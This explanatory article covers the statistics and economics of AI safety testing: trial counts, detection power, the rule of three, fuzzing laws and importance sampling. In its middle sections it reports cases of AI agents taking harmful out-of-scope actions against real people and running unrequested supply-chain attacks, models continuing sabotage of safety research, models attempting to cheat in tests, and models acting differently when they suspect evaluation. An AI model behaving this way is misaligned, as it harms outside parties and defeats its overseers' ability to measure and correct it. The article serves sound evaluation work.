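# Diminishing returns in AI safety testing, and when a cheap test can match an expensive one

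## What an evaluation budget buys

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something dangerous or tends to do so. Companies that build the most capable models run these tests before a release, and government institutes and outside firms run more. The results help determine which safeguards a model gets. The tests use an evaluation budget of computing power, money, staff and calendar time, and returns on that budget diminish. Testers usually learn much more from the first hundred runs of a test than from the tenth hundred, and adding more of one resource can stop helping when adding more of another has barely started to help. Testers therefore want to know when another dollar is worth spending and when a much cheaper test would have given the same answer.

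Suppose a developer has to decide whether to release a new model without extra safeguards against hacking. Its testers put together 100 hacking exercises and let the model attempt each one five times. Under a rule fixed in advance, the developer adds the safeguards if the model succeeds in at least 25% of attempts. Each exercise is an item (one question, task or scenario) and each attempt is a trial, so this test has 500 trials. Two probabilities describe how well the test serves the decision. Detection power is the probability that it reveals a problem when there is one, and the false alarm rate is the probability that it reports a problem when there is none. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls a missed problem a false negative and a false alarm a false positive, and ties false negatives directly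 to bad release decisions.

The success rate is itself a proxy for what the developer cares about. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that nobody tests for biological attacks by carrying one out, so evaluators measure something related, such as whether a model can supply the relevant information. The difference between what the test measures and the actual harm is another source of error, and running more trials doesn't reduce it.

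### Random and systematic error

Random error comes from chance: on another day the same model would have solved a few more exercises, or a few fewer. It shrinks as testers add trials. Systematic error sits in the test itself, in a faulty grader, say, or in exercises that are easier than real targets, and more trials of the same kind leave it where it was. One identity combines the two. Imagine repeating the whole test many times and averaging the squared distance between the result and the truth. Then

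mean squared error = (systematic error)² + variance

where the systematic error is the gap between the test's long-run average and the truth, and the variance is the spread of results around that average.

In tests of dangerous capabilities, a large part of the systematic error often comes from weak elicitation, a failure to get a model to perform as well as it can. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (*PaperBench*, 2025) asked AI agents (models that work through many steps with tools) to replicate machine-learning papers from scratch. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, with a standard error of 0.3 points. The team then changed the scaffold, which is the set of prompts, tools and control logic around the model, to stop the agent from finishing early and to tell it to work piece by piece. o1's score rose to 24.4%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%, which put o1 ahead. More trials with the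 first scaffold would have reduced the standard error without correcting for weak elicitation.

Suppose the developer's model would succeed in 30% of attempts if properly elicited, which is over the 25% line, but succeeds in only 20% because the scaffold is poor. The systematic error is 10 points however many trials the developer runs. If the trials are independent and equally hard, the variance of the measured success rate is 0.2 × 0.8 divided by the number of trials. The assumed price is $1.84 a trial, the average in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which ran agents 21,730 times for about $40,000. The typical error below is the square root of the mean squared error.

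| Trials | Cost | Typical error | Chance that the result reaches 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $29 | 14.1 points | 40% |
| 160 | $294 | 10.5 points | 7% |
| 1,600 | $2,945 | 10.05 points | under 0.001% |

The second tenfold increase in spending removes less than half a point of error. The last column is worse, because it is the detection power, and it falls. Only luck ever pushed this model's result over the line, and the extra trials remove the luck. Had the developer stayed at 160 trials and improved the elicitation until the model showed its full 30%, the typical error would be 3.6 points and the detection power 93%. (Whether the $2,650 saved would pay for that much elicitation is another matter.)

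The extra trials did reduce false alarms. For a different model that really can manage only 20%, the last column is the false alarm rate, which drops from 40% to 7% and then to almost zero. The developer cannot tell the two models apart from the results alone.

### Four ways to spend

Running more trials on the same items averages out random variation between runs. *Optimal stopping*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how extra trials usually cut uncertainty quickly at first, but later add cost with little gain in precision. Adding items reduces the effect of which ones happened to be chosen for the test. Both reduce random error, but repeats use computing power, while new items need people to write them. Each PaperBench grading rubric took several weeks, from a first reading of the paper to final sign-off.

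More effort per task means letting the model read and write more text, or work longer, before the tester cuts it off. This can reduce systematic error, because a model that is cut off too early looks weaker than it is. AISI reports that evaluations with fixed budgets can underestimate what agents can do, and that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. More effort does not always improve results. Kapoor and colleagues compared higher and lower reasoning settings of the same models in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and test, and the higher setting did not improve accuracy in 21 of them.

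Better design covers elicitation, grading, realism and access to the model, and it also mostly reduces systematic error. The effect can be large. One of the tests that Kapoor and colleagues run, CORE-Bench Hard, asks agents to reproduce published research. On the website of Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 77.8% with automatic grading and 95.5% with manual grading, a difference of nearly 18 points from grading alone. Design errors can also inflate a model's score. In a customer-service test, Kapoor and colleagues found that one scaffold contained actual test examples. They discovered this by reading logs after they had paid for the runs, and more trials would not have revealed it.

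Realistic tests can be expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, the head of the testing company EquiStamp says that a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test would need unpublished software vulnerabilities, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. At $1.84 a trial, $50,000 would pay for about 27,000 trials. Greater access to the model is sometimes cheaper, at least for the tester. Charnock and colleagues list forms of access such as versions of a model without refusals, which show capability that a refusal would hide, and the probabilities behind each output. Those probabilities can also reduce variance, so improving a test's design and reducing its random error are not entirely separate.

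### What tests cost

For older tests, where a model answers a fixed set of questions, the standard reference is *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), or HELM. Testing each commercial model cost between $85 and $10,926 at 2022 prices, and testing each open model took between 540 and 4,200 hours of graphics-processor time. The $85 was for a code-writing model that received about a tenth of the usual queries, and the cheapest model to receive the full set cost $168. *MedHELM* (2025), a medical successor, estimates that one update of its leaderboard, with nine models and 35 benchmarks (fixed sets of items with a scoring rule), costs at most about $11,739.

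Agents cost more to test because each trial is a long piece of work. The $40,000 that Kapoor and colleagues spent covered nine models and nine benchmarks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a consistent figure of $46,000 for a slightly later and larger collection of 242 passes (one agent going through one whole benchmark), or about $190 per pass. Costs vary widely between passes. Kapoor and colleagues paid an average of $13 per pass on their cheapest benchmark and over $450 on their most expensive, and they skipped one pass that they expected to cost about $20,000.

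The price of running a single benchmark can vary widely. GAIA is a set of questions that call for web browsing and tool use. In the table in Princeton University's *GAIA Benchmark*, which covers 165 questions, one pass costs between $4.97 and $1,686, and each score comes from a single pass. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives a higher figure, $2,829, from the live leaderboard as of April 2026. A more expensive run does not necessarily draw out more of a model's ability. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), Anthropic's Opus succeeded in 132 of 159 attempts at the easiest level for $31.72 with one scaffold, and in 121 for $66.61 with another.

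PaperBench is at the expensive end. Starace and colleagues estimate that running an o1 agent on one paper for 12 hours costs $400 and having a model grade the result costs another $66, so a pass through all 20 papers costs $9,320. Human experts needed tens of hours to grade a single attempt. Grading can now cost more than running the agent. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) puts grading at about $832 for the 20 papers, or $42 each, which is more than most of the agents it prices cost to run. It says that the cost of grading limits how often its researchers can repeat the test.

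Hugging Face calculates that running eight trials per item instead of one raises the cost of the $40,000 exercise to roughly $320,000 and that of a PaperBench evaluation to more than $75,000. Starace and colleagues' own figures give $74,560 for PaperBench, which is close to that estimate. The extra trials show how consistently an agent succeeds. On τ-bench, a customer-service test, Hugging Face cites a fall from 60% success in single trials to 25% when an agent has to succeed eight times out of eight. For a dangerous capability, the concern is usually that the agent succeeds even once, since an attacker may need only one success in eight.

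All these prices are somewhat uncertain. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) recalculated the cost of one published run of a software-engineering benchmark as $41.76, while the leaderboard listed $489.29. The figures differ because they account differently for cached text, which providers bill at a different rate. Prices also go out of date quickly. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, yet he expects thorough evaluation of the newest models to cost perhaps millions of dollars a year. Release decisions concern the newest models, so developers pay the higher price.

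### Time before release

A larger budget cannot always buy more testing time. In July 2026 testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often share one access point with a usage cap, so they cannot make up for the lost time by running more trials at once. Anthropic's rate limits had earlier kept Starace and colleagues from finishing their test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on PaperBench.

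It is less clear how steady the decline has been. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, has the fullest list of testing windows. Miclchen compiled it with an AI model's help and spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong. According to the list, the independent evaluator METR had six days to test o1-preview in September 2024 and three weeks to test GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, but AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most cases. Many companies never disclose their testing windows.

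A short testing period limits some kinds of work more than others. Kapoor and colleagues cut evaluations from weeks to hours by running them on hundreds of machines in parallel, but this does not speed up the design of new experiments. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments to take too long to develop. A tester in a hurry will therefore tend to run more trials, which reduces random error but not systematic error. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing sparks safety concerns* (2025) reports a claim by people who tested GPT-4 that they had six months and found concerning capabilities only after two months. The claim is second-hand and anonymous, but if it is right, a one-week test would have missed those capabilities.

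### What it means for a cheap test to match

A claim that a test at a tenth of the price matches the full one could mean that the cheaper test ranks models in the same order, gives the same scores, has the same detection power, or leads to the same decision. A test can easily do some of these without the others.

For safety purposes, ranking models in the same order is the weakest way a cheap test can match the full one. If a developer requires safeguards for models that score above 25%, and two models score 30% and 15% on the full test but 20% and 10% on the cheap one, the order is the same, but a developer relying on the cheap test would release the first model without the safeguards it needs. Much of the saving that researchers report for shortened benchmarks is what can be saved while keeping the ranking the same.

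A cheap test can fail to match an expensive one's scores even when it is a cut-down copy of it. PaperBench has a lighter version that skips running the code and costs less than half as much. The o1 agent scored 43.4% on the lighter version and 24.4% on the full test. The correlation between its results on the two was 0.48, so one score accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the other. Starace and colleagues recommend the lighter version only as a noisy first indication.

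Two tests can have the same average score but differ in how likely they are to detect a failure. If a model does something harmful in 1% of trials, the measured rate will average 1% whether the test has 20 trials or 200. But the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 18% with 20 trials and about 87% with 200.

The developer needs a cheap test to lead to the same decision as an expensive one, and how hard that is depends on the model. If the threshold is a 25% success rate, a crude test that is off by 20 points still puts a model that succeeds in 80% of attempts above it, but two careful tests may well disagree about a model at 27%. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* similarly treats a company's choice of coding agent as a decision under a budget, because the top-ranked agent may not be worth its extra cost. In a release decision, the threshold and the consequences of a miss or a false alarm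 take the place of the budget. A cheap test that led to the right decision on the last three models may have done so only because none of them came near the threshold.

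## How many trials it takes to find a failure

For some failures, even a single occurrence matters, whatever the average rate. For example, a developer will want to know if a model attacks a bystander even once during a test. The relevant measure is then the probability that a given number of trials will show the failure at least once.

### The detection formula

Suppose that the model fails with probability p on each trial and that the trials are independent. It gets through one trial without failing with probability 1 − p, through two with probability (1 − p)², and through n with probability (1 − p)^n. In every other case the tester sees at least one failure, so

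detection power = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, the first hundred trials give a detection power of 63%. The second hundred raise it to 87%, the third to 95% and the fourth to 98%. Each hundred costs the same, but the gain shrinks from about 63 percentage points to 23, then 8, then 3.

The number of trials that gives 95% power is the n for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is almost exactly −3, and for small p the denominator is close to −p, so n is about 3/p.

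| Failure rate per trial | Trials for 95% power | Cost at $10 a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | $290 |
| 1 in 20 | 59 | $590 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $2,990 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $29,950 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $299,560 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | about $30 million |

Going from 95% to 99% power takes about 54% more trials, whereas finding a failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many. Rare failures still matter for a popular model. With a million conversations a day, a failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations happens about 100 times a day.

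Ten dollars is also a low price for a long agent run. In AISI's Zero Energy, a simulated company network, a model has to gain administrator control. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run cost $168 with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with the older GPT-6 Astra. At those prices, the 299 trials for a 1-in-100 failure would cost about $50,000 or $128,000. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, so 299 of them back to back would take 192 days. A later section covers methods that need fewer than 3/p trials because they use more information than a count of failures.

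### What a clean result rules out

If testers run n trials and see no failures, the same equation can be used to bound the failure rate p. A high failure rate would make that result unlikely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the rate at which the result would have only a 5% chance of occurring, which is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. The bound is about 3% after 100 trials without a failure and about 0.1% after 3,000.

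The 95% means that if the true failure rate is above 3/n, fewer than one in twenty tests of n trials will find no failures. It isn't quite the probability that the rate is below 3/n, which also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

The bound is loose for small tests. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. Twelve runs without a failure are still compatible with a 22% failure rate. (The shortcut 3/n gives 25% because it slightly overstates the bound when n is small.) The older GPT-5.6 Sol never completed the exercise. If it also had about a dozen attempts, its true success rate could still be 22%, and an attacker with five attempts at that rate would succeed at least once about 71% of the time.

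The bound also matters when testers compare models. AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage of safety research that was already under way, and found that Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3% and Opus 4.7 never. A test that finds no failures needs at least 99 independent trials to rule out a rate as high as Opus 4.6's 3% with 95% confidence, and 42 to rule out Mythos Preview's 7%.

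None of this accounts for systematic error. The rule of three bounds the failure rate under the conditions of the test, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, put several models at a point in a simulated task where an earlier model had been about to harm a real person. Opus 5.5 never went ahead. The researchers think this may be partly because its reasoning showed more awareness that it might be under evaluation. Another thousand runs without a failure would tighten the bound on Opus 5.5's failure rate when it suspects a test, but would provide little evidence about how it behaves otherwise.

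### A measured case

That investigation followed an incident in July 2026, when AISI discovered that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken harmful action against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI then built a simulated test to find out whether OpenAI's models would do something similar, and published the results on 28 September 2026.

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The team had a language model write 100 scenarios. In each one, an agent has a hard security exercise to solve, earlier attempts have failed, and internet access appears to be on by accident. They ran every scenario five times, with a limit of 200 turns. Other language models simulated everything the agent touched, so nothing it did could reach a real system. OpenAI's filters against cyber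 misuse were off. Language models graded the runs, and people checked the grading.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed the unrequested harmful action in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. At these rates, the formula gives a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in 9 runs of GPT-6 Astra or 47 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. At $10 a run, that costs $90 for GPT-6 Astra and $470 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

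Other bad behaviour that AISI has measured is about as easy to find. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of AISI's cybersecurity test runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. At those rates, detecting an attempt with 95% power takes 23 and 37 runs respectively. A test with hundreds of runs is much larger than needed to detect failures this common. The extra runs are used to estimate the failure rate and see how it varies.

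GPT-5.5's clean result is weaker evidence than it looks next to the other two, because Souly and colleagues tested it on a smaller subset of the scenarios. They still expect the result to be indicative. Excluding a failure rate as high as GPT-5.6 Sol's would take 47 independent clean runs.

Souly and colleagues call these rates lower bounds, because some runs used up their budget before the model could reach the last stage. The rates also depend heavily on how the instructions are worded. GPT-6 Astra took some kind of harmful out-of-scope action in 26 of 50 runs on ten scenarios that the team had picked because they triggered such actions most often in early testing. When the team added one line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the count fell to 4 of 49, which raises the number of runs needed for 95% power from 5 to 36. So p describes a model in a particular situation,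 and a tester who picks the wrong situation may need seven times as many trials to find the same behaviour. The researchers also think that GPT-6 Astra's awareness of the simulation may have driven some of its actions, in which case the test overstates how often it would act this way in real use.

### Repeating one item

The figures of 9 and 47 runs apply when each run uses a new scenario. Repeating one scenario mostly provides evidence about that scenario.

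The July incident is a good example. AISI had run a single security challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs, or 8%, an agent took harmful action on the live internet. AISI catalogued 19 separate actions, but dividing 19 by 122 would overstate the share of runs at 16%, because several actions came from the same run. The 8% isn't a rate for AI agents in general, since 17 of the 19 actions came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. It also doesn't show how often the behaviour would appear in other challenges, because all 122 runs used the same one. To find out, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 different simulated scenarios, ran eight models on them, and found that other models did the same sort of thing in a range of similar situations.

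Suppose that one scenario in ten causes a failure in 60% of trials, the other nine never do, and the tester can run 50 trials. The average failure rate is then 6%.

| How the tester spends 50 trials | Detection power |
|---|---|
| 50 scenarios, once each | 95% |
| 10 scenarios, five times each | 65% |
| 1 scenario, 50 times | 10% |

If one scenario in ten triggers the failure, a tester who runs a single scenario 50 times has a nine in ten chance of having picked a harmless one, and more repeats won't help. By the rule of three, 50 clean runs normally bound the failure rate at about 6%. But if each scenario either always or never triggers the failure, 50 clean runs spread over ten scenarios give no more information than one run of each, and the bound rises to 26%.

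Testers can save staff time by generating new scenarios automatically, as Souly and colleagues did. But 100 scenarios generated from one set of instructions may miss the same failures, which would make them less informative than 100 independent ones.

### Lowering the threshold for a report

So far a single failure has been enough to report a problem, which only works if the grader never mistakes harmless behaviour for a failure. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless trials, and a developer runs 100 trials each on a safe model and a model with a real problem. On average, the grader flags one trial for the safe model and six for the other. The developer has to decide how many flags are enough to report a problem.

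| Flags needed for a report | Detection power | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 63% |
| 2 | 98% | 26% |
| 3 | 94% | 8% |
| 4 | 86% | 2% |
| 5 | 72% | 0.3% |

Lowering the threshold from four flags to two raises the detection power from 86% to 98% without extra trials, but it also raises the false alarm rate from 2% to 26%. More trials can improve both at once. With 200 trials and a threshold of six flags, the detection power is 98% and the false alarm rate is under 2%. The value of this gain depends on the decision at stake, which a later section covers.

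When failures are rare, most of the transcripts the grader flags are false alarms. A test for a 1-in-10,000 failure needs about 30,000 trials, which will contain around three real failures and, with this grader, produce around 300 false flags. Someone then has to read about 300 transcripts to find the three failures, and the $300,000 in the earlier table doesn't include the cost of that work.

A tester can also lower the threshold by counting milder behaviour. Souly and colleagues sorted the models' behaviour into stages, and the first two, which include looking into a possible target, have no effect on anyone outside the test. Reporting a problem at that point would flag models that run out of budget before doing anything worse, but also models that were going to stop.

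### Failures nobody has listed

Everything above assumes testers know which failure they are looking for. AISI knew because the failure had already happened. Testers have no p to put into the formula for failures that nobody has listed, but the test record still contains some information about them.

The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is the standard tool for finding the chance that the next trial will have a new kind of outcome. It groups the trials by kind of outcome, with "nothing went wrong" as one kind. The chance is roughly the share of trials whose kind of outcome occurred exactly once.

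To see why, we can imagine that each trial in turn had come last. It would have shown a new kind if its kind appears only once in the whole record. Algebra gives the same result. If kind i has probability p_i, the expected number of kinds seen exactly once in n trials is the sum over all kinds of n × p_i × (1 − p_i)^(n−1). Dividing by n leaves the sum of p_i × (1 − p_i)^(n−1), which is the chance that one trial shows a kind missing from n − 1 others.

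Suppose a developer runs 200 varied trials of a coding agent. Nothing goes wrong in 170 of them. The agent deletes files without permission in 15, falsely claims to have finished in 8, and uses a password it happened to find in 3. The remaining 4 trials each show a failure that appears in no other trial. The estimated chance that the next trial will show a new kind of failure is therefore 4/200, or 2%, so the developer should expect about one new kind in the next 50 trials. At $10 a trial, finding it would cost about $500.

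The estimate is noisy when few kinds of failure have appeared exactly once, and when none have, it is zero even though unseen kinds may remain. When no trial has failed, the rule of three is the better guide, because its bound covers every kind of failure the grader can recognise. The estimate also depends on how finely the testers divide failures into kinds, and it does not indicate how severe the next kind will be. A grader that looks only for listed failures will record a new kind as no failure.

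### The exponential cost of discovery

Good–Turing estimates how many trials the next discovery will take. Software security has better data than AI testing on how that number grows as a search goes on, because of a technique called fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of partly random inputs to see whether any of them break it. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time in total. They tested 263 programs for six hours, four times each; another 25, each with at least one known vulnerability, for six hours, 20 times each; and a last group of six for 96 hours, ten times each.

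The researchers simulated larger fleets of machines by recording when each discovery happened and dividing the times by 2, 4, 8 and so on, as though the machines had generated the same inputs faster. This assumes that machines share their findings instantly and without overhead, so it overstates how well large fleets perform.

Each doubling of the number of machines added about the same number of vulnerabilities. In the 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, this pattern accounted for more than 97% of the variation. A tester who wants one more vulnerability in the same time might need twice as many machines, and twice as many again for the one after. Extra machines helped much more with finding the same vulnerabilities sooner. With 512 machines, it took less than a minute to find what one machine finds in 5 hours 40 minutes.

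In the group of six, some programs did worse than the rule. For one, 64 machines covered no more of the program than eight did. Another did better than the rule. Its coverage unexpectedly began to grow faster, and a three-month run showed two straight-line phases instead of one, so a search that has slowed down may speed up again.

If vulnerability i turns up with probability p_i per input, the expected number found in n inputs is the sum of 1 − (1 − p_i)^n over all vulnerabilities. Each one goes from almost certainly missed to almost certainly found as n passes 1/p_i. Doubling n therefore finds vulnerabilities that are half as likely as the last ones found. If there are about as many of these as in the previous step, each doubling finds about the same number of new vulnerabilities.

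Suppose an AI model has many kinds of failure. The most common occurs in 1% of trials, and each of the others occurs half as often as the one before it. On average, 100 trials find 1.5 kinds, 1,600 find 5.3, and 102,400 find 11.3. At $10 a trial, going from 5.3 to 11.3 kinds costs about a million dollars.

Undiscovered failures get rarer in proportion to the number of trials. After 1,600 trials, the chance that the next one shows a new kind of failure is about 1 in 1,100, and after 102,400 it is about 1 in 71,000. This is reassuring if the remaining failures are accidents of ordinary use and about equally bad, but less so if one of them is catastrophic or if someone who finds one can trigger it on purpose. Diminishing returns also slow attackers down. Böhme and Falk imagine a company that goes from 25,000 machines to 2.5 million, finds five new critical bugs and fixes them. Under their law,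 an attacker with the same fuzzer would need 250 million machines to find another five.

### Whether the law carries over to AI models

The arithmetic applies to anything a tester finds by repeated sampling. Whether the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of failures found depends on how the failures are distributed. Böhme and Falk state that their exponential law fails when all the bugs are equally likely or when only one is left. The fuzzing data can't show how failures are distributed in AI models. The AISI results show that rates differ a lot between scenarios, which is consistent with an uneven distribution but doesn't establish the particular shape the law requires. A developer could check by plotting the number of distinct failures found against the logarithm of the number of trials. A straight line would mean the law holds for that model and testing method.

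A large practical difference between fuzzing and AI testing is the price of a trial. Most of the programs in the study ran more than 1,000 inputs a second, so a six-hour run tried over 21 million. At $10 each, that many AI trials would cost $216 million. AI testers work at the very beginning of the curve, where the common failures are. Böhme and Falk quote a practitioner who said that fuzzing everything a little "is pretty lucrative". The equivalent for an AI developer would be to try many situations a few times each.

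The amount of testing needed grew exponentially in the study even though both fuzzers were adaptive, meaning that they keep any input that reaches new parts of a program and build on it. In a preliminary experiment, 32 adaptive fuzzers that didn't share their findings did little better than 32 that didn't adapt at all. A lack of sharing might also limit AI testing, where several outside teams often examine the same model separately.

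Once somebody has described a failure and built a test for it, checking the next model takes few trials if the failure is still common, as the 9 and 47 runs show. This is probably the finding that carries over best.

### A new method restarts the curve

Böhme and Falk print several replies from security practitioners, who recommend building a better fuzzer instead of buying more machines. One points out that the difficulty of a bug isn't fixed, and that better ways of generating inputs can cut the cost of finding it by orders of magnitude. Böhme and Falk agree, and this is consistent with their law, which holds the fuzzer constant. A new method changes the p_i. If a failure appears once in 10,000 trials with ordinary prompts and once in 100 with prompts aimed at it, the cost of 95% power falls from about $300,000 to about $3,000.

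In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, AISLE extends the reply by arguing that each new AI model or gain in capability exposes a new tail of bugs that earlier tools could not find. AISLE says this is why fuzzing never found all the bugs in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. AISLE is a vendor with an interest in this conclusion, but the long record of new bugs found in old software supports it.

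AISI's simulated test is an example from AI. The scenario-writing instructions described the sort of situation that tends to bring out the behaviour, and most scenarios began with a summary of earlier failed work, so the testers didn't have to run the hours of work that would normally come first. This makes each trial cheaper and probably also raises p. However, a failure rate measured in situations chosen to provoke failure is not the rate in ordinary use.

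The reply also has limits, because a new curve flattens too. The new curve also makes the old one less reassuring, since a Good–Turing estimate covers only the failures that the current method can reach. A developer whose last thousand trials showed nothing new may have found nearly every failure that its prompts can bring out, while a different kind of test would find a new one on the first day. It is also not obvious which method to try next. AISI found its method by studying an incident, and it expects to scale that approach up to find related failures. Help Net Security quotes AISI as saying that spotting failures no earlier model has shown "remains an urgent and open technical question".

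## Estimating very rare failures from small tests

By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate of p takes about 3/p clean trials, which is more than anyone can run for systems that need a very small p. Some safety-critical computer systems must fail less than once in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years, and running a thousand copies in parallel would still take more than three centuries. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini recall that such requirements prompted their earlier paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), which described the requirements as near or beyond the limit of the state of the art. Modelling the software's internal structure, instead of treating it as a closed box, still requires an impractical amount of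 testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but recognises that such tests can demonstrate ultra-high reliability only with great difficulty.

Driverless cars reach the same limit at a much lower level of reliability. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and the research organisation RAND counts 32,719 deaths and 2.3 million reported injuries on those roads in 2013, or about 1.09 deaths and 77 injuries per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that it kills people no more often than human drivers do, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. One death would raise the figure to about 435 million. For injuries, 4 million miles without one would be enough. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving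 to Safety*, concluded that test-driving would take hundreds of millions of miles, when no developer had logged much more than one million. Waymo's own reports, cited by the road-safety institute IIHS, give about 39 million driverless miles across three cities in 2024, about a seventh of the 275 million.

### Testing where failures happen

Suppose a model fails only in a situation that arises once in 1,000 uses, and fails there 10% of the time. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. A tester who samples ordinary use at random needs about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, while one who tests only in that situation needs 29.

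The second tester will see a failure rate of about 10%, which is a thousand times too high for ordinary use, so the results need reweighting. This is called importance sampling. If situation x comes up with probability p(x) in ordinary use and the tester picks it with probability q(x), each failure in it counts as p(x)/q(x) of a failure:

estimated failure rate = (sum of p(x)/q(x) over all failed trials) / (number of trials)

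In the example, the weight is 0.001/1, so 10 failures in 100 trials give the correct estimate of 1 in 10,000. Targeting reduces the number of trials needed to measure the rate by as much as it does for detecting the failure. Reducing the standard error to a fifth of the rate takes about 250,000 random trials or 225 targeted ones.

The estimate depends on knowing p(x). If the dangerous situation occurs in 1 in 200 ordinary uses rather than the assumed 1 in 1,000, the estimate is five times too low, and running more trials won't correct it.

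The tester also has to know where to look. Suppose another dangerous situation, which nobody has thought of, makes up 1 in 500 of ordinary use and also causes failures 10% of the time. The true failure rate is then 3 in 10,000, but the targeted test still gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000, with a small standard error. To avoid this bias, q(x) has to be above zero wherever the system can fail. Drawing half the trials from ordinary use ensures this and makes the estimate right on average, but almost every individual test is still wrong. In a test of 1,000 trials, a failure in the known situation now counts as 0.002 of a failure, and a failure anywhere else counts as 2. About nine times in ten, the test finds no failure elsewhere and gives an estimate of roughly 1 in 10,000. Otherwise it usually finds one, and the estimate is about 21 in 10,000.

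Testers of driverless cars know a good deal about where to look for failures. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes tests in which a real automated car drove on highway and urban test tracks among simulated traffic steered by neural networks. According to Michigan Engineering (2023), the researchers trained the networks only on safety-critical moments, so that the car met dangerous manoeuvres far more often than it would on a road. This made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster, and the researchers say the estimates remain unbiased. If the whole speed-up applied to the 275 million miles, between 2,750 and 275,000 miles would be enough.

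Records of ordinary driving supply p(x) by showing how often other drivers take each dangerous action. But they don't make it easier to find crashes that start with something outside the records, such as a sensor fault in unusual weather.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A language model can fail because somebody gives it an unusual prompt. It can also fail on an ordinary prompt, because it picks each token partly at random and occasionally produces a bad sequence.

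In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested estimation methods on three very small models. A "failure" meant that the model's top choice for the next token was one particular target token, and the inputs were random tokens from eight specified distributions. The models were small enough to run on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution, which gave close approximations of the true probabilities to check the estimates against. Wu and Hilton picked target tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, then allowed each method only 65,536 runs. Random sampling with that many runs would usually not produce the target token even once.

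They compared importance sampling with a method they call activation extrapolation. Importance sampling searches for inputs that push the model towards the target and reweights them. Activation extrapolation records activations (the numbers that pass between a model's layers) on ordinary inputs, without searching for a failure. It then fits a probability distribution to them and estimates how much of that distribution would lead the model to output the target. Their better version splits each recorded activation into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. This assumes the two parts are independent.

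Importance sampling did better, and both beat random sampling. A plain bell curve fitted to the model's scores barely beat guessing a constant. But search isn't always the right approach, as Wu and Hilton show with a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic scrambling function. No feasible search would find an input that produces a chosen output, yet the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

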